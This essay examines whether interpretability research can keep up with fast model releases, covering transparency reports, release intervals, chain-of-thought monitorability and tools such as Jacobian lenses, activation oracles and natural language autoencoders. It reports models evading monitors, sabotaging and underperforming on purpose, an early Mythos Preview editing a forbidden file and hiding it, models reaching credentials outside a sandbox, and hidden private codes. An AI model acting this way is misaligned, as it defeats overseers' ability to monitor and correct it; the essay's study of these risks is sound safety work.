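The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion taken from each. No later report in the comparison gives an equivalent breakdown, although the Llama 3.1 report explains Meta's data processing better than the Llama 2 report does. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. DeepSeek's stayed at 6 for three releases, then fell to 5, 4 and 3.

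A new release can also lose credit on some requirements while its total score stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family of fully open models, both met 17 requirements, but not the same 17. OLMo 3 gained credit for describing its crawling, the mix of subjects in its data and its hardware. It lost credit in other areas, including its model dependencies, the earlier models it was built on or with. These dependencies are among the most useful facts for an interpretability researcher, because a quirk can be harder to detect in a model that learned it from another model's outputs, as Szablewski and colleagues found.

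These results probably overstate how much knowledge disappears. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation toward a release only if the developer explicitly said it still applied, so some of the 38 losses may be facts that were still true but that the developer didn't restate. Some comparisons were also between branches of a model family rather than between a model and its direct successor. ChatGPT did the initial scoring, though both authors then checked every entry. Even when an old description is still accurate, researchers are worse off if they have to guess whether it applies.

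The audit covers only models with open weights, which outsiders can study most easily. Its open-weight group met an average of 5.2 out of 24 requirements, compared with 16.1 for models whose developers also released training code and data. TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* cites a fall in companies' average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It also describes a naming problem at Google like the one with GPT-4o. Stable Gemini names normally refer to a fixed version, but names that include "latest" can switch to a newer one.

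With each release, a developer could briefly state which model it was built from, whether the pretraining data changed and which parts of the old report still apply. This wouldn't explain the network, but it would help researchers decide what to retest first, and it would take very little time because the developer already knows the answers.

### Would slower releases help?

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier, which might seem to be the direct answer to short release intervals. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), he wants AI to advance slowly enough for safety practices to stay ahead of what models can do. He presents this as a way to manage the risks while staying competitive with China and delivering benefits in areas such as medicine.

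Safety practices include much more than interpretability, so a company could satisfy this condition with better security, stricter limits on what AI agents may do and more outside testing, without understanding its models any better. Amodei had linked extra time to interpretability more directly in his 2025 essay.

Anthropic's release dates don't show a slowdown so far. Its first release after the call, Opus 5.5, came 60 days after Opus 5, which is the average interval between Opus releases. New Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models followed within 48 days. The new Fable model came 69 days after its predecessor, while the previous interval between Fable models was 84 days.

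This doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. Work on these models must have begun well before September, and Amodei asked for a pace that safety practices can match, not a minimum number of days between releases. But Anthropic's interpretability team has no more time to study each version than it had before.

A company that slowed down alone would also put itself at a disadvantage. If Anthropic waited 120 days between Opus models while everyone else carried on, the lead on Epoch's index would typically change hands twice in that time. Customers might move to competing models that nobody had studied any more carefully. Companies therefore have good reason to want an agreement that covers their competitors, and there is reason to doubt that any of them will wait very long without one.

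Even an agreement might achieve little if it slowed only the releases. Suppose researchers produce 100 findings every 60 days and 80% of findings survive each release. Under the earlier formula, $g/(1-s)$, their stock levels off at 100/0.2 = 500. If the interval doubles to 120 days, they produce 200 findings per version and the stock levels off at 200/0.2 = 1,000, provided each release still changes the model by the same amount.

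But the company might keep training at the old speed and release half as often. Each release would contain two rounds of changes, so only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the findings would survive it. The stock of findings would level off at 200/0.36, or about 556, only 11% more than before. For understanding to build up, the models have to change more slowly.

Spacing out the releases would still give researchers longer to examine each version while it was current. With 120 days between releases, an 82-day study would appear before the next release instead of after it, and developers could use the extra weeks before a launch to retest their tools.

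Users can get some of this benefit without any slowdown. Anthropic keeps its models available for at least a year, so a hospital could stay on a version that researchers had already examined and move to the next one only after they had examined that too. The hospital would give up some capability, and someone would have to examine each version, which for a closed model means relying heavily on the developer. Anthropic already uses an older model in place of a newer one for a different reason. Help Net Security reports that it reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8.

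## Whether models become harder to read as they become more capable

Extra time to study each version helps less if each version also takes longer to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect more capable models to be harder to read, while Cammarata expects bigger models to be easier to read. Both views could be partly right, because a model can be hard to read for different reasons. It may be larger, represent more concepts, or do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

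### Size and the number of concepts

Larger models take more work to interpret. A researcher who wants one sparse autoencoder per layer has to train 16 for a small model and 80 for a large one, and each of the 80 takes more compute because the activation vectors are longer. But computers do this work, and a network with more weights may just be more redundant, so size matters less than whether the larger model represents more concepts.

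Amodei thought that models become harder to read as they become more capable. He guessed that even a small model has a billion concepts, and wrote that bigger models are "more complicated still". Anthropic's figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is firmer, but it counts entries in a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues reported that about 65% of the 34 million entries in their largest dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were.

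It's tempting to measure growth by comparing dictionaries for successive models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one for GPT-4, which makes this comparison possible:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 16,000 | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Paulo and Belrose |
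| GPT-4 | 16 million | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| Base model of GPT-4o | 2.1 million | Wang and colleagues |

The size of a feature dictionary doesn't measure a model's complexity, because researchers choose it before training the dictionary, according to their computing budget and what they want to use it for. GPT-4o's dictionary was about an eighth the size of the older GPT-4's, but that doesn't mean GPT-4o has an eighth as many concepts. A larger dictionary also divides the same concepts more finely. If a model represents 50 cities in 10 countries, a dictionary of 10 features for that model might have one per country, a dictionary of 50 might have one per city, and a dictionary of 500 might separate Paris as a holiday destination from Paris as a seat of government.

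A fairer comparison fixes the reconstruction error and asks how many features each model needs to reach it. Gao and colleagues did this for models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, allowing 32 active features at a time, and found that larger models needed more features. I would treat this as weak evidence of growth if

 anything, because a larger model has longer activation lists, so the same 32 features have more numbers to account for. Size is also not the same as capability, since developers can make a model more capable without making it larger.

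### What a model writes down

Most leading models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. This gives people a way to follow a model without interpretability tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this an opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

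A model's written reasoning is informative partly because the model can't solve some problems without it. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. It can then do at most 80 dependent steps before it produces a token. To solve a problem that takes 200 such steps, it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, over at least three tokens. A model that can do more before each token needs to write down less, so people who rely on the text see less of how it reached its answer.

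OpenAI's researchers have scored monitorability by giving a monitor the model's output, then multiplying the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it correctly clears. If the monitor catches 90% and clears 80%, the score is 0.72. If the model then stops mentioning half of what the monitor used to catch, the score falls to 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. Misbehaving less often doesn't in itself lower a model's score, because the first share is calculated only from cases of misbehaviour.

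OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that this holds at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone don't explain the drop.

A related measure is controllability, or how often a model follows an instruction about its own reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

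In March 2026, six months before Astra's release, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presented this limitation as good news for safety. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% on reasoning 10,000 characters long. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the difference in length explains part of the gap between 0.3% and 60.9%. But GPT-5.5 Thinking and Astra were compared at the same length, so length does not explain the rise between them.

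OpenAI says its most worrying results come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. Astra sometimes succeeded, both in certain sabotage tasks and when deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also behaved better overall, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests.

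For Anthropic's models, the evidence is less precise. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, treats "opaque reasoning" as a capability worth assessing separately. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities than before, though Anthropic doesn't consider them strong enough to invalidate its safety argument. Anthropic presents that argument as a set of changes from the previous assessment. Mowshowitz worries that this makes it easy to dismiss each small change, even when the old argument no longer holds.

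With Mythos 5.2, the difficulty is different, because people can read in its text that it suspects it is being tested but can't easily tell how it would act without that suspicion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials placed outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

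### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes by measuring controllability and how well models solve problems without a chain of thought. Models were better at solving problems without one when their base model had lower perplexity (was better at predicting text) and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

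The perplexity result is the most worrying, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user draganover compiles evidence for the same link and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. The post cites OpenAI's study, so it isn't fully independent support. If the link holds, developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving out an optional training step.

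One of the architectural changes may be "recurrent depth", which Astra reportedly uses (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). A model with recurrent depth passes activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Three passes through 80 layers would allow 240 steps, enough for the 200-step problem without any written reasoning. OpenAI maintains that the technique explains little or none of Astra's lower monitorability. Recurrent depth could still complicate other tools, because layer 12 would have different activations on each pass, and a probe trained on the first pass might not work on the third.

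The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. The March study found that a common form, which rewards answers that software can check, reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. These findings could both be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards, so neither is enough on its own to extrapolate from.

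Controllability and unwritten reasoning are also only proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power per answer. Some of the loss in readability therefore comes from developers choosing to save computing power, and they could choose differently.

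Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ is a reader's uncertainty about the output $Y$ and $H(Y \mid C)$ is what remains after reading the chain of thought $C$. If two answers seem equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes the reader 90% sure of one of them, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits.

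They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because it had been compressed or trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The reward uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. But reasoning that predicts an answer well, and so scores highly, can still omit the motive behind it, which is what people most want to know. The decline now looks less inevitable, but the result doesn't show that developers could reverse it in a model like Astra.

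### Reading activations instead

Even when a model writes less down, its activations may still be readable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have been able to change, then covered its tracks and presented this as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" became active as it did so. A tool that translates activations into words described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

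Such gaps between text and activations went beyond a few odd cases. According to the newsletter writer akulakov, the model's system card reports that in about 29% of test sessions, the model internally represented that someone was testing it but didn't write this down. The figure depends on the same kind of translation tool, which can produce false output, and there is no transcript of the model's thoughts to check it against. Still, Mythos Preview was among the most capable models of its time, and researchers could find recognisable concepts in it that its text left out.

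The Jacobian lens is another way to do this. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026. Let $x$ be the activations at some layer and $y$ the later numbers from which the model computes its next words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of $y$ would change if someone nudged each entry of $x$. The table differs from one piece of text to the next, so the method averages it over a large number $N$ of token positions:

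$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right|_{n}.$$

Researchers then multiply new activations by $\bar{J}$ and see which words score highest. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens would show "Texas" in the middle layers, even though the model writes only "Austin".

Averaging can fail when a few positions give very noisy values. Suppose one activation raises the score for "Texas" by 2 at each of three positions but lowers it by 6 at a fourth. The average is zero, so the lens misses the concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In the example,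 it would drop the fourth position and recover the value of 2. The result is still a single map for each layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the old lens.

In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the new lens was more reliable than the original at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary. Their public demonstration uses Qwen3.6-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The original lens was also among the techniques that gave Szablewski and colleagues uneven results.

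Gurnee and colleagues connect what the lens reads to a "global workspace". The term comes from a psychological theory in which the mind makes a small amount of information available to many otherwise separate processes. The equivalent in a language model would be a limited set of active concepts that many later components use. If most of a model's important reasoning passed through this workspace, people could follow it without explaining everything around it, and the rest of the model could grow without adding as much to read.

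The lens alone can't establish that, because it is built to find concepts that have a consistent effect on the model's words. If a concept makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, like "Texas" in the example, its effects can average out even when both are real. The lens could also miss reasoning that never takes the form of a word. To find out how much passes through the workspace, researchers would have to remove its contents and see which abilities the model loses.

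### Models built to be readable

Developers could train models that are easier to read instead of waiting for better tools to read them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small model's weights to be exactly zero throughout training, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then gave the model simple Python programming tasks and, for each task, removed the parts of the model it didn't need.

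One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the circuit for this, one neuron detects quotation marks and another registers whether they are single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. A person can follow the whole procedure. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

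In a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improves this tradeoff, so a larger sparse model can be both more capable and more readable than a smaller one. At least on simple tasks, then, more capable models are not always harder to read. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

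Nor would such a model automatically stay readable through an update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights, including those that are zero. Merging a LoRA adapter could undo the sparsity in one step. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.1\\0.1&1.1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no zeros left. A developer could instead keep the same weights at zero during every update. No new connections could then appear, so researchers would have a short list of places to check, although the existing connections could change strength and take on new jobs. If a new version were trained from scratch, researchers would have to find its circuits again, but each should be smaller and quicker to explain. These are inferences from how updates work, and someone would need to test them.

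### Measured and assumed difficulty

The best evidence that models are becoming harder to read concerns their written reasoning, because OpenAI ran the same kinds of test on successive models and the results got worse. This lowers $g$, the rate of new findings in the earlier formula for the understood share, because investigators have to extract from activations what they could once read in plain text.

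Growth in the number of concepts would raise $c$ instead, but there is much less evidence about this growth. The comparison within the GPT-4 family suggests that larger models need larger dictionaries, but it doesn't show how much the number of concepts grows per release. That rate matters a lot, because removing this growth from the earlier invented example raised the long-run share from 10% to 25%.

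Researchers don't yet know whether activations themselves are getting harder to read. The tools for reading them change along with the models, so to find out, researchers would have to apply one lens, fitted the same way each time, to several generations of models and test it on reasoning steps they already know, such as "Texas" as an intermediate step to the answer "Austin".

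## Whether AI systems can do the interpreting

Most of the estimates so far assume that people do the interpreting. If AI speeds up interpretability as much as it speeds up model development, short release intervals matter much less. If both became four times as fast, a new Opus might come out every 15 days instead of every 60, but researchers would learn as much in 15 days as they used to in 60.

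Equal speed-ups only keep things as they were, though. Let AI multiply the pace of interpretability by $a$ and the pace of releases by $b$. The new findings per release then change from $g$ to $ga/b$, and the long-run understood share becomes

$$\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{g}{1+c-s}.$$

Under the earlier invented example's starting assumptions, the share settles at 10% whenever AI speeds up interpretability and development by the same factor ($a = b$). It settles at 20% if interpretability becomes eight times as fast and development four times as fast, and at 5% if interpretability becomes only twice as fast while development becomes four times as fast. So AI raises the share only if it speeds up interpretability more than development.

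### From labelling neurons to answering questions

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 was active and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. They then had GPT-4 predict, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. They scored each description by how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, but only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1.

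Anthropic later used the same general idea to label features from sparse autoencoders. These features are easier to describe than neurons, but a labeller can only label the features the autoencoder has learned, and there may be none for the concept that matters.

Activation oracles do without a dictionary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept another model's activations as part of a question. The question contains placeholders followed by ordinary words, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add a vector $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activations $h$:

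$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The scaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$, so vectors from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles were trained on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were about which words came just before or after the passage that produced the activations. The oracles were then tested on models that withheld information. For example, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

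The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, yet they worked on these fine-tuned versions without further training. An oracle can therefore still work after at least a narrow update. Training a new one is also quick. It took 90 GPU-hours for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, or about 11 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

Their answers are much less dependable. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses, and because they didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, the oracles often answer even when they have little to go on. An oracle also gives no account of how the model computed anything. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the original passage from the activations and then answering as any reader would. (The secret-word test avoids the simplest form of this, because the word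 isn't in the passage.)

The wording of a question can lead to a misleading answer. For example, an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can build a plausible answer around the word "Russian", whatever the activations contain.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dropped the question and asked for a description. Since nobody knows the correct description of an activation, they scored descriptions by a round trip:

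1. They run the model under study on a text and record its activations $h$ at one layer and position.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives $h$ and writes a description of up to a few hundred words.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its own estimate, $\hat{h}$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

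They report the result as the share of variation in the activations that the round trip preserves,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produces an error of 1 and the reconstruction an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

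This score does not require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer's output became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The round-trip training then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the text stayed readable.

They tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a different rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something the model was using.

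The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native speaker. The researchers suspected, and then found, training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They began investigating during the audit before the model's release, so in this case interpretation kept pace.

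### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a secret motive. It tried to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned from a fictional study that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits.

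Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method but without access to the model's training data. Without the method, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. If a developer ran the agent ten times and each attempt had an independent 12% chance of being correct, there would be a 72% chance of getting at least one correct report. But about nine of the ten reports would be wrong, and someone would have to work out which to believe. In the test, another Claude model could grade the reports because the researchers knew the answer.

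The researchers also knew which layer to train the autoencoder on, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they used a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned some of the odd habits but not the motive behind them. With a new model, nobody would know the right layer in advance.

### Fixing a failure without explaining it

AI agents can also work on a model's faults directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's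 scores and tried again.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. Going from 60% to 80% on a test, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

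In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A current model may therefore be able to do useful safety work on its successor in the time between releases.

But hardly any of this required an explanation of the failures. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which can work without anyone knowing why it flattered people. The agents came closest to interpretability in their work on disguised harmful requests, where they combined safety training with editing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had reported the refusal direction in 2024, and the agents applied the idea to Phi-4-mini, a later model. This fits the DeepMind team's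 expectation that methods outlast findings about particular models.

A fix of this kind shows that people can change a behaviour, which is one of the practical goals that Sharkey and colleagues count as understanding. It helps much less in predicting when the behaviour will return. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to retest each fix after an update, as with a probe. The agents also need a test to improve on, so they can't fix failures nobody has noticed yet.

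### Fluent descriptions can be false

Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. The description of the rabbit couplet, for example, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and didn't become rarer with more training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true.

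Dingeto shows why the round trip doesn't catch such errors. Suppose a description says that a text concerns a Korean king named Jungjong, and someone changes the name to Sejong. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same activations either way, training doesn't teach the verbalizer to get the name right. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims this way, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The actual share is probably higher, because the test often misses real dependence. A claim can also be true without affecting the reconstruction, so the 2% doesn't measure how many claims are true. Still, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that any particular detail is correct.

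In small artificial settings, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the wording was false but the reconstructor had learned to decode it. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their own autoencoders, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. So invented detail currently looks like the bigger problem for the models people actually use.

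In practice, a description can be treated as a hypothesis and checked with a different method. In one audit, Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and an attribution graph confirmed this. Probes can also help. When Dingeto trained a model to keep chosen information readable, a probe separated the verbalizer's true claims about that information from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training. The training covers only information that someone thought to choose beforehand.

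### The interpreter changes too

A verbalizer is a language model that reads the activations of one other model, so a developer has to maintain it as that model changes. Updates may not be much of a problem, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw verbalizers transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. A newly trained model needs a new verbalizer and a new reconstructor. For Gemma 3 27B, the round-trip training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The same training for the largest commercial models would need far more computing power, but it could probably still fit between two releases.

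Checking the new verbalizer is harder than training it. If its descriptions mention deception more often than the old one's did, the model may have changed, or the two verbalizers may simply describe the same thing differently. A new version of the Jacobian lens raises the same problem. Researchers can't always find the cause by running the new verbalizer on the old model, because a verbalizer trained for one architecture can't interpret activations from another unless they are first translated.

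A developer could instead test every new verbalizer on texts whose content people know and on copies of the model with a planted motive. Claims about what an ordinary model suspects or intends can't be checked this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them indirectly. They rewrote the prompts in 11 evaluations to look more like real use, which should make a model less likely to suspect a test. In all 11, the descriptions then mentioned testing less often or equally often, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. I think this is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track suspicion, but it doesn't show that their percentages can be trusted.

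The verbalizer may also not be fully independent, because it starts as a copy of the model it describes. This probably helped in the audit of the Haiku model, because the copy had also absorbed the fictional study. But a copy may share the original's limitations too. If a model has a hidden trigger that it can't describe, its verbalizer may be unable to describe it either, though simpler tools such as probes might still detect it.

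### Whether people would understand anything

Even accurate AI interpreters could produce explanations that people never read. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Applied to every token of a 10,000-token conversation, it would generate 5 million tokens of explanation, as much text as several dozen novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the method on every token of much longer texts.

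AI systems can summarize this material, but then people depend on the summaries. Anthropic already filters the records of its own AI agents in a similar way. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for closer examination and passes roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000, to people. These records describe what agents did, but people would probably have to treat explanations of a network the same way.

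To keep their agents' work readable, Chen and colleagues required the agent to write a short paper before each experiment, explaining its method and the reasons for it. A monitor, which was another copy of Opus 4.8, rejected the method if the code did something different. People could then read the paper instead of the code, but the agents produced 1,601 methods, which tended to become more complicated as a run went on.

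*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to judge, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a model for bad reasons.

One reply is that people rely on others' understanding all the time. No physicist has checked all of physics, and a hospital doesn't need every doctor to know how an MRI scanner works. If an AI interpreter's predictions keep proving correct in cases people can check, it seems reasonable to trust it somewhat in cases they can't.

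The analogy with science is weakest on error correction, though, which matters most. Science works partly because independent people find one another's mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The cases people can check may also differ systematically from those they can't. I would count an AI's finding toward the understood share only if people can test it or use it, which excludes most of what an automated interpreter would write.

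### How fast each side is speeding up

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on AI's role in the company's development work. In the table below, the figures on code and training speed come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last row comes from IT之家.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80% in May 2026 |
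| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up Claude achieved on a small training program | about 3 times in May 2025 | about 52 times in April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

All of these figures are self-reported, and none directly measures how much faster models improve. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI made them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

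The 26% figure is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. Claude examined the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged how automated each kind of task was. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

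The gaps between Opus releases haven't steadily shrunk, so the release dates don't clearly show the speed-up either. AI may instead be making each release a bigger change. That would make it just as hard for interpretability to keep up, because fewer findings would still hold for the new model and researchers would have more to explain.

None of these figures is for interpretability alone. The closest comparison in Anthropic's account is a safety project that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in around a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, but the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

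That project had a numerical score, as did the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to score. Chen and colleagues worry that harder failures will appear only in tasks lasting days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. I think feedback is even harder to get in interpretability, because researchers can score how well a description reconstructs an activation but usually can't score whether the description is true. This is a reason to expect $a$ to be smaller than $b$.

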